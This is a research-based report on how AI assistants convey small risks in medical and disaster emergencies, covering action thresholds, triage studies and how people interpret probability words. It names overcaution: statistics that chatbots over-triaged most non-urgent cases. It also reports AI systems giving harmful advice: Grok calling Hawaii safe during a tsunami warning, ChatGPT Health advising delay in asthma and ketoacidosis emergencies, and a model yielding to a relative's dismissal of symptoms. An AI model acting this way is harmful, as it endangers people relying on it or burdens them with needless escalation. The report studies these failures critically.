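# How AI systems should communicate small risks to people in time-critical emergencies

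## Small risks in emergencies and who gives advice about them

Emergency risk communication is the practice of telling people about a danger, and what to do about it, while they still have time to act. For most of its history the advisers were human: dispatchers, nurses, poison specialists and officials who issue warnings. Millions of people now also ask AI assistants, which are systems built on large language models that answer questions in text or speech. In an invented but ordinary case, a woman writes at eleven at night that her husband, who is 52, has had a tight feeling in his chest since dinner. He thinks it is heartburn and wants to go to bed, and she asks whether she should worry. The assistant replies that heartburn or a strained muscle is more likely, but that a heart attack can feel the same and can kill within the hour, so she should call an ambulance now. If the assistant had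 mentioned only the more likely causes, its reply would still have been true, but the couple would probably have gone to bed.

Reports describe ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, both helping and harming people in emergencies. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) describes how Ayrin Santoso, in San Francisco, used ChatGPT when her mother in Indonesia suddenly lost vision. The family blamed fatigue, but ChatGPT warned of a hypertensive crisis (dangerously high blood pressure) and a possible stroke. Her mother measured her blood pressure, which confirmed the fear, and went to a hospital. TechRadar's *We almost let my dad sleep through a stroke* describes another family who credit ChatGPT with a similar rescue. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) reports that the man alleges ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms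 that preceded a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. OpenAI chose the first story and a plaintiff brought the last, so these cases are evidence that such things happen but don't show how often.

### Three kinds of small risk

An emergency is time-critical when delay itself does harm. Someone whose heart has stopped begins to suffer brain damage within minutes, so waiting for a better opinion would harm them. A suspicious mole may be just as deadly, but taking a week to get a better opinion does little harm.

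In this report, a small risk is a low probability of a grave outcome. There is no fixed cutoff. A 5% chance that chest pain is a heart attack counts, and so does a chance of one in several thousand that a bump on a toddler's head has caused bleeding in the brain. The probability at which acting becomes better than waiting depends on how much harm would come from acting unnecessarily and from waiting when action was needed.

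People in an emergency can face three different risks at once, and an adviser who confuses them will mislead people. Hazard risk is the chance that the feared danger is real or will strike, such as the chance that chest pain is a heart attack or that a wildfire ten miles away will reach the street tonight. An honest adviser admits that the danger may well be absent and gives the instruction anyway, for example: "This is probably not a heart attack. Call now, because it could be one."

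Action risk is the chance that the recommended act does harm. Chest compressions can break a rib, and a family that leaves home at night on a crowded, smoky road can crash. An AI system should state this risk together with the larger harm that the act prevents. Bystanders may never start compressions if they hear only about broken ribs, but they still need the warning because they may otherwise stop in alarm when a rib cracks.

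Remaining risk is the chance of harm still left after everyone has done the right thing. A severe allergic reaction can return hours after an adrenaline injection has stopped it. Smoke can still reach people who shelter behind a closed door, as firefighters advise when the stairs are impassable. Nobody can promise that the person will now be fine, though it is natural to say so. An honest reply acknowledges what the person has done right and names the signs that mean they should seek help again.

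The woman in the opening example could face all three risks within fifteen minutes: that her husband is having a heart attack, that an aspirin will make an ulcer bleed, and that he will die even if the ambulance comes quickly. A sentence about "the risk" would leave her guessing which one it meant.

### Absolute risk, base rates and triage

Absolute risk is the number of people affected out of a stated number, such as 2 in 10,000. Relative risk compares the risk in two groups. If a drug raises the chance of a stroke from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, the risk has doubled in relative terms and risen by 1 in 10,000 in absolute terms. Both statements are correct, but "doubled" sounds much worse and would also describe a rise from 10 in 100 to 20 in 100, so someone who has to decide what to do tonight needs the absolute figure.

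The base rate is how common a danger is among people in the same position, before anyone looks at the details of the case. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 50 of every 1,000 people who ask about chest pain are having a heart attack, and that pain spreads to the arm in 30 of those 50 and in 95 of the other 950. Then 30 of the 125 people with arm pain, or 24%, are having a heart attack. That is nearly five times the base rate, but about three in four people with arm pain still have something else. If the base rate were 10 in 1,000, and arm pain were as common as before among people with and without heart attacks, about 6% of people with arm pain would be having a heart attack.

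Nobody knows well how common serious conditions are among people who ask AI assistants about their symptoms. Most published figures on chest pain come from patients who had already gone to a hospital or called an ambulance, so they or someone near them had judged the pain alarming. People who ask an AI assistant from home are probably at lower risk on average, though some of them ask because they are trying to talk themselves out of calling an ambulance.

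Numeracy is the ability to understand and use numbers, including probabilities. It varies more than educated people tend to expect. Some university graduates, when asked whether 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 is the bigger risk, choose 1 in 1,000. Fear and hurry probably make such mistakes more likely.

Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs help. Under-triage is judging a case less urgent than it is, which can leave someone having a heart attack at home. Over-triage is judging a case more urgent than it is, which can send an ambulance to someone with heartburn and make it unavailable to anyone else. An adviser can always reduce one error by accepting more of the other, but needs better information to reduce both.

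### Who gave the advice before AI

An emergency call normally reaches a dispatcher, also known as a telecommunicator or call-taker. The dispatcher first asks where the caller is, so that help can set out even if the line drops, and then asks what has happened. Early in the call, the dispatcher also asks whether the patient is awake and breathing normally. The dispatcher usually reads these questions from a script on cards or a screen, and the answers place the call in a category that determines which vehicles go and how fast. While help is on the way, the dispatcher stays on the line and gives instructions, such as how to press on a wound or begin CPR (cardiopulmonary resuscitation, chest compressions with or without rescue breaths).

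The dispatcher cannot see the patient either. Dispatchers can do the job because doctors made the hard decisions in advance, when they wrote or approved the script. Many scripts go straight to compressions if the person is neither awake nor breathing normally, so nobody on the call has to weigh the odds that the person has only fainted. Language models have begun to enter this work too. *DispatchMAS* (2025) reviews experiments in which models classified the urgency of calls and summarized what callers told dispatchers. In some, the models' triage showed moderate to strong agreement with paramedics' triage.

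Poison lines handle a narrower range of problems with more expertise. A pharmacist, nurse or toxicologist asks what the person swallowed, how much, how long ago, and how much the person weighs. Many calls end with advice to stay home and watch for particular signs, and the specialist may call back to check. Nurse lines, and national services such as England's NHS 111, serve the many people who are worried and do not know whether they have an emergency. They recommend a level of care, which can be an ambulance, an emergency department, an appointment, or rest at home.

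In a public warning, an official sends one message to everybody in an area, by siren, television or phone alert, and cannot ask who lives on a hill or who has no car. But everyone gets the same words at the same time, from an authority that is accountable for them. An adviser speaking to one person can ask questions, fit the instruction to that person, and notice and correct misunderstandings, though two callers may get different answers.

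In a disaster, people get both kinds of advice. They seldom act on a warning at once, but first check it against their neighbors, the television and social media. Disaster researchers call this milling, and it uses up time people may need. Some now check with chatbots too. The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025) reports that in July 2025 Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, told one user that "Hawaii is safe" while the state was still under a tsunami warning and before the waves had arrived. Four minutes later it correctly told another user that evacuations were under way. Unlike a siren, a chatbot can give people conflicting information about the same warning.

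The same inconsistency appears in answers to non-urgent questions. The newsroom CalMatters tested a chatbot run by Cal Fire, California's state firefighting agency (KPBS, 2025). The chatbot listed items when asked what to put in an "evacuation kit", but not when asked about a "go bag" or a "wildfire ready kit".

AI assistants combine features of private advice and public messaging. Like a nurse on the phone, an assistant responds privately to one person's situation, but a single model handles an enormous number of these conversations. A model that tended to play down chest pain would do so wherever people asked about it, whereas a nurse with the same habit would affect only her own callers. There would also be no public message in which others could notice the mistake and correct it.

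### How many people ask AI assistants

The most widely circulated figure comes from OpenAI, which wrote in January 2026, "More than 40 million turn to ChatGPT every day with healthcare questions." This counts people worldwide, although most of the document concerns Americans. OpenAI's use of "healthcare" also includes insurance and billing, the subject of nearly 2 million messages a week. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026), an exclusive report on the document, kept the word "globally" but changed "healthcare questions" to "health information". The source does not support citing the figure as 40 million patients or 40 million Americans.

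The weekly figures are higher. In January, one in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users asked about healthcare each week, or more than 200 million people. By July, OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) put the number asking "health-related" questions at more than 300 million a week. Part of the rise could be due to a change in definition, since "health-related" may be broader than "healthcare".

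National surveys cover decisions closer to those that matter in an emergency. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults from June 2026. A third (34%) had used chatbots for at least one health reason, 25% to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. The health research organization KFF (2026) polled 1,343 adults a few months earlier and found that almost the same share, 16%, had used AI in the past year to help decide whether to seek care. In both polls, therefore, roughly one American adult in six had used AI for a triage question. Among everyone who had used AI for health, 65% said that getting quick or immediate advice was a major reason. Among users with household incomes under $40,000, 32% said that being unable to afford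 a provider was a major reason.

None of these figures counts emergencies separately. The closest is from *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026), which sorted more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's assistant Copilot. About 11% were questions about symptoms and health concerns, and about a third of those, or 3% to 4% of all the conversations, were about new or unexpected symptoms. This share is only a rough guide to how common emergencies are, because most such symptoms will be harmless and some emergencies will be classified under other topics, such as medication or the health of infants. Even so, if just one in a hundred of the 40 million people who ask ChatGPT health questions each day had an urgent problem, that would be 400,000 people a day.

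In the same data, symptom questions rise in the evening and at night and are more common on phones. Axios' *Phones fuel more personal AI prompts* (2026) describes questions asked on phones as more urgent and more emotionally sensitive than those typed on computers. OpenAI adds that seven in ten US health conversations happen outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm. The hours outside that window make up 15 of the day's 24, which makes the figure less striking, though people sleep through many of them.

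In about one in seven of the Copilot conversations about symptoms, the user was asking on behalf of someone else, such as a child or an aging parent. The assistant then gets its facts secondhand.

Outside rich countries the stakes may be higher, because anyone else who could give advice is further away. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found 15,555 health conversations. Symptom questions made up 15% to 18%, a larger share than in the Copilot data. The volunteers came from an online work platform and do not represent their countries, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

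### What an assistant can and cannot do in an emergency

An assistant answers within seconds, at any hour and in many languages, and it will explain the same step five times without impatience. It can also help people who are far apart, as it did for Santoso, who was an ocean away from her mother. Unlike a dispatcher, it may have a record of what the user has said before about illnesses and medicines, but it may not use that record well. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had a second AI model grade ChatGPT's answers. Of the conversations that had looked safe in isolation, it rated about one in four unsafe for that user, given what the user had disclosed in earlier chats. No clinician checked these ratings, and they measure how risky the advice was, so they can't establish whether anyone was injured.

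Unless the user sends a picture or video, an AI assistant must rely on a frightened person's description. It cannot feel a pulse or smell gas. It usually cannot call for help, and it often does not know where the user is. An emergency dispatcher can send someone to the address when a caller goes silent, but when a user stops typing, the assistant waits without knowing whether the user has collapsed or just stepped away.

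An assistant could matter most to people who have nobody to call. *HandsOnAid* (2026) presents a first-aid assistant that runs without an internet connection. It scored 2.51 out of 5, and its developers warn that a system at that level could harm someone who followed its advice. They add that where emergency services are nearby, contacting them should always come first. With nearly all current assistants, the user has to make that call, and the wording of the assistant's answer can affect whether they do.

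## When a small chance of disaster is reason enough to act

The husband with the tight chest could die if he goes to bed with a heart attack, whereas calling an ambulance for heartburn would lose him an evening and the crew an hour. That difference matters even though his objection to calling is fair, since even the assistant thinks heartburn more likely. In 1975, two Boston physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, turned this kind of comparison into a formula. *Therapeutic Decision Making* shows how to calculate how sure a doctor must be that a patient has a disease before giving a treatment that can itself do harm. The same formula applies to ambulances, evacuations and other precautions.

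### The action threshold

Call the hazard risk p. Let B be what acting gains, compared with waiting, if the danger is real, and let C be what acting costs if it is not. The danger is real with probability p and absent with probability 1 − p, so acting is better on average when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

The right-hand side equals C − p × C. Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (B + C) > C, and dividing by B + C gives p > C / (B + C). The value on the right is the action threshold, p*:

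p* = C / (B + C)

If the probability of danger is above p*, acting as if the danger were real is better than waiting. When B and C are equal, p* is 50%, so people should act only if the danger is more likely than not. When B is much larger than C, p* can be tiny.

Suppose, for illustration, that the trouble of a needless trip to hospital is C = 1 and the benefit of going promptly with a real heart attack is B = 200. (B is an average, because some people who stay home survive and some who go still die.) The threshold is 1/201, or about 0.5%. If the husband's risk is 2%, the average benefit of going is 0.02 × 200 = 4 and the average trouble is 0.98 × 1 = 0.98, so he should go. Of 50 people in his position, 49 would make a needless trip, and the other would get a benefit 200 times as large as the trouble of one such trip.

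Nobody knows that B is 200 times C, but the advice doesn't depend on the exact figure. At a risk of 2%, going is right as long as B is more than 49 times C. If B is 200 times C, going is right whether the risk is 1%, 5% or 30%. An adviser only has to judge whether the risk is above the threshold, which is usually easier than estimating the risk, so an assistant should tell people what to do even when it can't give them a number.

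An assistant can tell someone that a danger is unlikely and that they should go now without contradicting itself. "Unlikely" means that the chance is below 50%, but going is justified whenever the chance is above the threshold for acting, which can be much lower. An assistant that told people to wait whenever the danger was unlikely would in effect be using a threshold of 50%, which would make sense only if missing a heart attack were no worse than wasting an evening.

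The threshold rises when the action is itself dangerous. Suppose the only way to the hospital is to drive through flood water, and C is 20 instead of 1. The threshold is then 20/220, or about 9%, and a 2% risk no longer justifies the drive. The water is just as dangerous to a man who really is having a heart attack, which lowers B and raises the threshold to about 10%. But a phone call to the emergency services does almost no harm whatever the state of the road, so the same 2% still justifies the call. Each action has its own threshold, so an assistant that learns of the flood should change the action it recommends without playing down the chest pain.

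C also includes the harm to anyone else who needs the ambulance. It varies from person to person, since ambulances are free in some countries but can lead to a large bill in others. An assistant can't know all of this, but for a possible heart attack, B is so large that C would have to be much larger to change the advice.

### When to ask a question first

*The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) extended the method to cases where a doctor can order a test before deciding whether to treat. The doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability of disease is below a lower threshold, treat without testing if it is above an upper threshold, and test if it is in between. An AI assistant's equivalent of a test is a question to the user, and its main drawback is delay.

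The chest pain example shows how accurate a question must be to be worth asking before sending someone to hospital. Sending everyone with a 2% risk gains 4 − 0.98 = 3.02 per person on average. Suppose the assistant first asks a question whose answer correctly flags 95% of heart attacks and clears half of the harmless cases. The gain becomes 0.02 × 0.95 × 200 − 0.98 × 0.5 × 1 = 3.31, slightly better than sending everyone, provided the delay does little harm. If the question flags only 85% of heart attacks, the gain falls to 2.91, so asking first is worse than sending everyone. Even if the user answers instantly, the question must flag about 88% of heart attacks to break even. Few questions about symptoms are that accurate by themselves, so for a possible heart attack the assistant should usually give the instruction first and ask its questions while help is on the way.

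### False alarms

If 49 of every 50 people whom an assistant sends to hospital turn out to be fine, they may stop listening to it. The formula can account for this cry-wolf objection by adding the lost trust to C. Suppose the husband has a 10% chance of a real emergency later, worth 200 as before. If tonight's false alarm makes him less likely to heed a warning about that emergency, each percentage point of the drop adds 0.1 × 0.01 × 200 = 0.2 to C. The threshold would rise from 0.5% to 2% only if a single false alarm made him about 15 percentage points less likely to respond next time.

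Tornado warnings are a good place to look for such an effect, because about three-quarters of US warnings are false alarms. Researchers who have looked for it disagree. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared deaths and injuries from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher false-alarm ratio (the share of warnings that no tornado followed). When the ratio rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount by which areas differ from the average), expected deaths rose by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%.

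*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor et al., 2015) compared what people said they had done after a warning with their county's false-alarm record. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim et al., 2019) made a similar comparison, with four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, but found that neither the county's false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings it had received predicted whether people took shelter.

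Simmons and Sutter measured the outcome that matters most, but they could not tell whether the people who died had ignored a warning. Places with many false alarms may also differ in other ways that their analysis did not account for. Survey respondents reported their behavior directly, but they may have misremembered what they did or said what sounded responsible. Both survey teams also found that people's beliefs about how often warnings were false did not match their county's real ratio, so if false alarms do weaken the response, it is probably not because people keep an accurate count. The effect may be real in some regions and negligible in others.

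This evidence supports treating false alarms as harmful, but it doesn't show an effect large enough to justify an AI assistant telling people with chest pain to wait. Unlike a siren, an assistant can say beforehand that there is probably no danger. Someone who hears "this is probably heartburn, but go now" and then learns that it was heartburn has no reason to think the advice was wrong. That should protect trust, although none of the three tornado studies tested it.

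### How ChatGPT Health triaged 60 cases

By this threshold, under-triaging a possible heart attack is far worse than over-triaging one. The best-known measurement of how often an AI product makes each error is a test of ChatGPT Health, a feature OpenAI launched on January 7, 2026. A team at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it two days later. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Medicine* in February, reported that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies.

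The team wrote two versions of each of 30 medical situations, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as blood tests and vital signs. They ran each of these 60 short written cases, or vignettes, under 16 conditions, varying the patient's race (Black or white) and gender (man or woman), whether someone had played down the symptoms, and whether there was an obstacle to getting care. This gave 960 answers. Each prompt told ChatGPT Health to choose one of four lettered options: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency room now. Three physicians had already set the right answers using published guidelines. For half the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighboring options. The main results come from the other half, which had a single right answer.

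| Right answer | Answers | Not urgent enough | Correct | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | – | 35.2% | 64.8% |
| Doctor within weeks | 128 | 6.2% | 93.0% | 0.8% |
| Doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 1.2% | 76.9% | 21.9% |
| Emergency room now | 64 | 51.6% | 48.4% | – |

ChatGPT Health did worst at the two extremes. It recommended medical care for about 65% of the people who could have stayed at home. The share was 95% when the prompt gave only symptoms and 34% when it included measurements. Much of the over-triage may therefore have been caution when information was missing. Most of these errors would also have done little harm. Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that the advice was to take steps like scheduling an appointment, and that no imaginary patient without an emergency was sent to the emergency room. The second claim is wrong if it includes patients who needed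 a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, because ChatGPT Health sent 22% of them to the emergency room.

The missed emergencies matter more, and they came from only two conditions. ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, rather than emergency care, in 28 of 32 answers about asthma attacks and 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people with diabetes.

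The asthma patient was 36 and had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the version with measurements, the patient's oxygen was low and carbon dioxide had begun to rise, an early sign of respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health identified that sign in at least one explanation, but it repeatedly cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. In one answer it wrote that the attack "doesn't appear immediately life-threatening". In the diabetes case, it often correctly identified ketoacidosis but still advised waiting for an appointment.

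These errors seem to come more from misjudging when to act than from failing to notice the danger. ChatGPT Health advised waiting because breathing had not obviously failed yet, but emergency treatment for asthma does the most good before breathing fails. Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, told OPB (*ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, 2026) that the chatbot went wrong in complicated cases with an "element of time", sometimes overestimating and sometimes underestimating how long a patient could wait.

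ChatGPT Health did much better on textbook emergencies. After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the team tested it on stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. It sent the patient to the emergency room in all 128 answers. Adding these to the original 64 would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure measures how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general, because each depends on which emergencies the researchers chose.

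In the peer-review file that *Nature Medicine* published, the same reviewer argued that the 960 answers were a weaker test than they sound, since varying race, gender and the other details hardly changed the outcome. This criticism is fair, because repeating one asthma case 32 times shows that the failure on that case is consistent but gives little evidence about other cases.

### When someone plays the symptoms down

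People asking for help in an emergency often repeat someone else's opinion, such as a husband's insistence that it's only heartburn. Ramaswamy and colleagues call such a remark an anchoring statement. They found that it had a large effect on the borderline vignettes, which had two acceptable answers, with an odds ratio of 11.7. An odds ratio compares the odds of something happening in two groups. ChatGPT Health departed from its usual answer in 8 of 240 cases (3.3%) without the remark and in 32 of 240 (13.3%) with it, so departures became four times as common, rather than almost twelve times. The odds ratio is larger because the statistical model compares answers within each medical case.

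The departures were split almost evenly, with 21 of the 40 toward less urgent care and 19 toward more urgent care. In the vignettes with a single right answer that called for prompt care, under-triage was slightly lower with the remark (13.4%) than without it (17.9%), a difference that could easily be chance. So the study shows that a relative's opinion can make ChatGPT Health's advice less stable in borderline cases, but not that such remarks make it miss clear emergencies.

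Another model may be more susceptible to anchoring statements. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave some of the original prompts to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In the symptoms-only case of ketoacidosis, it recommended emergency care in 8 of 8 prompts without an anchoring statement and in only 1 of 8 with one. For asthma, the figures were 5 of 8 and 2 of 8. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 32 of the same prompts. The samples are small and cover only two cases, but a fall from eight to one in a clear emergency is worrying because families do tell each other not to fuss.

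The Mount Sinai team found no significant effect of race or gender, though their data were too sparse to rule out a substantial one. They also found that a banner directing users to a crisis line appeared in only 4 of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. In one scenario, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when no laboratory results were included and in none of the 16 when normal results were added, although normal results are no evidence that someone is safe from suicide.

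### OpenAI's reply and the answer format

OpenAI objected that people do not use its product this way. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study's design was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". In Medical Economics, a spokesperson said that ChatGPT Health is meant for conversations in which users answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people had access while the company worked on its safety. Given that limited access, Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) was wrong to put the tool's users at about 40 million a day, which is OpenAI's figure for everyone who asks ChatGPT about healthcare.

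Ramaswamy and colleagues used unusual prompts that required ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, pick exactly one letter, state its confidence, and choose even if it would normally ask a question first. They replied to reviewers that a fixed format makes answers comparable, and that real users, who give messier and less complete information, would be unlikely to get better results.

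Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested how much the answer format matters. In their first experiment, they wrote their own asthma case and gave it to five models, 25 times per format. When the models had to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 picked emergency care 4 times, Google's Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. When they could answer in their own words, all three recommended emergency care every time. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats. Taken alone, these results would suggest that having to choose a letter explains most of the missed emergencies.

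Their second experiment complicates this. They ran the 60 original vignettes through six models, each either newer than the one behind ChatGPT Health in January or from another company, and varied the wording and answer format separately. The models gave an acceptable answer 81.8% of the time with the original prompt, 78.7% when a patient-style message allowed a free answer, and 84.4% when the same message demanded a single letter. The differences were larger on the four emergency vignettes, where under-triage was 17% with the original prompt, 50% with free answers, and 21% with a patient-style message and a forced letter.

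So free answers did not fix the models' errors, and on the emergencies they appeared to make things worse. The scale partly explains this. Every free answer that counted as under-triage told the patient to get care the same day, but the four letters have no option between "now" and "within 24 to 48 hours". Also, 60% of the free answers made the next step depend on something the patient should check or report, as a chatbot normally would in a longer conversation. Fraile Navarro and colleagues concluded in an earlier version of their paper that the format, not the models' ability, caused the failures, but they withdrew that stronger claim in the new version.

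Their results show that 52% is not a stable estimate of how often AI models miss emergencies. But same-day care is not always soon enough. For someone whose asthma is getting worse after four uses of an inhaler, "see a doctor today" may work at ten in the morning but fail at ten at night, when the clinics have closed. An instruction to go to hospital if breathing gets worse also leaves patients to decide, while short of breath, whether they are bad enough to go. OpenAI is right that conversation can help, but the chest pain calculation shows that follow-up questions are useful only if they miss very few real cases and take little time.

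The January results also describe an early product. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant is better at recognizing when urgent care may be needed, and in July OpenAI opened a health section in ChatGPT to US users generally. The asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes are public, so anyone can check whether the newer models still advise waiting.

### Psychiatric emergencies

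*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, April 2026) found mostly the opposite error. It tested models from eight companies on 112 vignettes, a quarter of them emergencies. Each chatbot received all the relevant facts in one long message and chose among four levels of urgency, much as in the Mount Sinai study. Of the chatbots' 786 errors, 763 overstated the urgency. The chatbots understated it in 23 of 415 answers about emergencies, or 5.5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 16% because many of the answers concerned the same few cases.

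The chatbots were least accurate on people who needed an assessment within a week, choosing the right level for 20% of them and a more urgent one for the other 80%. Clinicians also disagreed with one another more about intermediate cases, so some of the more urgent choices may be defensible. The researchers repeated the test without defining the four levels or mentioning psychiatric triage, and asked only for a one-sentence recommendation. The chatbots then recognized 96% of emergencies and still erred mostly toward urgency. This makes it less likely that requiring them to choose a letter caused the pattern.

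The few missed emergencies resemble the asthma failures. The chatbots often recognized that someone was deteriorating badly or could no longer keep themselves safe, but recommended an assessment within 24 to 48 hours because the person had no active suicidal intent or was not currently violent. In both studies, models treated the absence of one well-known warning sign as a reason to wait. The chatbots' stated confidence did not help identify the 23 misses, since it was high for all of them. ChatGPT Health's confidence was little better as a guide, averaging 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong.

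The two studies used different cases and models, and Weilnhammer and colleagues tested the models without the extra instructions and safety systems of a finished product. The headline rates therefore don't show that chatbots handle psychiatric emergencies ten times better than medical ones. Weilnhammer and colleagues also point to a result for OpenEvidence, an AI tool that doctors use to search medical research. It under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies on the same 60 medical vignettes given to ChatGPT Health.

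The psychiatric study also provides evidence about why the chatbots differ. They ranked the cases by urgency similarly but set different thresholds between the levels. Those that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more, as one would expect if they differed mainly in their thresholds. The researchers then worked out a fixed rule for correcting each chatbot's labels. When they applied these rules to reworded messages about the same cases, accuracy improved and the chatbots caught just as many emergencies. Nobody yet knows whether the rules would work on new cases, but the result suggests that some over-triage does not improve safety.

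Overall accuracy is a poor guide to which chatbot to prefer, because it counts a missed emergency and a needless referral as equally bad. With the illustrative weights from the chest pain example, a missed emergency counts as 200 units of harm and a needless referral as one, so the 23 missed emergencies would total 4,600 units and the 763 over-triaged answers only 763. But emergencies are much rarer in life than in the benchmark. Suppose that 1 in 100 people who ask about their mental health has one. Among 10,000 people, the benchmark's error rates would then produce five or six missed emergencies (about 1,100 units of harm) and about 6,000 needless escalations (6,000 units). That overstates the harm of over-triage, because most of the errors were by a single level, such as advising an assessment within a week when routine care would do. Even so, an assistant that treated every worry as an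 emergency would do considerable harm.

*CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of 11 models giving triage advice to patients, found that better prompting improved results across most medical specialties. But over-triage remained high in several, especially for infections and breathing problems. Breathing problems were also where ChatGPT Health had made most of its dangerous under-triage mistakes.

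## How people and AI models understand words and numbers for small risks

An assistant can judge the urgency correctly and still mislead people with its choice of words. It could tell the woman whose husband has a tight chest that a heart attack is "unlikely", that it is "possible", or that 2 in 100 people like him are having one. All three could describe a 2% risk, but she would probably form a different idea of its size from each. Words that stand in for numbers, such as "rare" or "unlikely", are called verbal probability terms. Since the 1960s, researchers have studied how people understand these terms, but they began testing language models on them only in the past few years.

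### What people take "rare" and "common" to mean

The broadest evidence on health comes from *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021), a review of 33 studies. In 24 of them, people without medical training were asked to put a number on a term. On average, they took "rare" to mean a 10% chance, but study averages ranged from 7% to 21% and individual answers from 0% to 80%. "Common" averaged 59%, with study averages from 34% to 71% and individual answers from 10% to 100%. Because individual answers overlap, one patient may think a "rare" side effect is more likely than another patient thinks a "common" one is.

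Choosing a slightly different word doesn't help much. On average, people interpreted both "uncommon" and "unlikely" as about 18%, and "very common" (60%) as hardly higher than "common". They adjusted a little for severity, reading "rare" as 10% for a severe event and 14% for a mild one.

Drug regulators use the same words far more strictly. In 1998 the European Commission proposed fixed meanings for words describing how often side effects occur in medicine leaflets. "Very common" means at least 1 in 10 people, "common" means from 1 in 100 up to 1 in 10, "uncommon" from 1 in 1,000 up to 1 in 100, and "rare" from 1 in 10,000 up to 1 in 1,000. Anything less frequent is "very rare". The average reader therefore takes "rare" to mean a risk 100 times the top of the official range. In two studies with 1,053 participants in total, 70% gave a figure outside the official range for the word they read.

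Part of this gap may come from how researchers ask the question. Few people asked for a percentage will think of writing 0.05. In one of the studies that Andreadis and colleagues reviewed, breast cancer patients could choose only among figures from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, and 58% of them chose 1 in 10,000 for "rare". Many people may have only a vague sense of the word until they have to give a number. The 10% average is therefore less reliable than it looks, but a patient reading a chatbot's answer at home has no list of figures to choose from.

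Experts also disagree with one another about what probability words mean. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* compared how people who use avalanche warnings in Scotland and the forecasters who write them understand the same terms. Users' estimates for "likely" ranged from below 10% to 100%. Ten of the 19 forecasters put "likely" at 50% or less, and one put it at 8 slopes in 100. Some forecasters may consider even a 10% chance of triggering an avalanche high because the outcome can be fatal. If so, they are using "likely" to mean "likely enough to matter", which mixes a probability with a judgment about what to do.

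Politeness also affects which words people use for risks. Andreadis and colleagues cite an experiment in which polite speakers described risks as smaller than less polite speakers did. A listener who suspects the speaker is being polite can't tell whether "possible" is an honest estimate or a gentle way of saying "probable".

### What changes when people get a number

Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014), in *Words or numbers?*, pooled ten randomized trials that compared the European terms with numbers. Participants read a short drug leaflet that described side effects using either the terms or numbers, then estimated how likely the side effects were. Those who read the terms gave higher estimates in nearly every comparison. The average gap was 35 percentage points for "common", 32 for "very common", 11 for "uncommon" and 10 for "rare".

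Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, report that 120 patients taking statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, put the chance of a "rare" side effect at 18.0% on average when they read the word and at 2.1% when they read the equivalent number. For "common", the averages were 34.2% and 8.1%.

Numbers made the error much smaller but didn't remove it. An estimate of 2.1% is still more than 20 times the top of the official range for "rare". In the trials that reported accuracy, only 9% to 50% of the participants who had read a number gave the right probability afterwards. Büchter and colleagues suggest that some participants had trouble with numbers and that others may have believed their own risk was above average.

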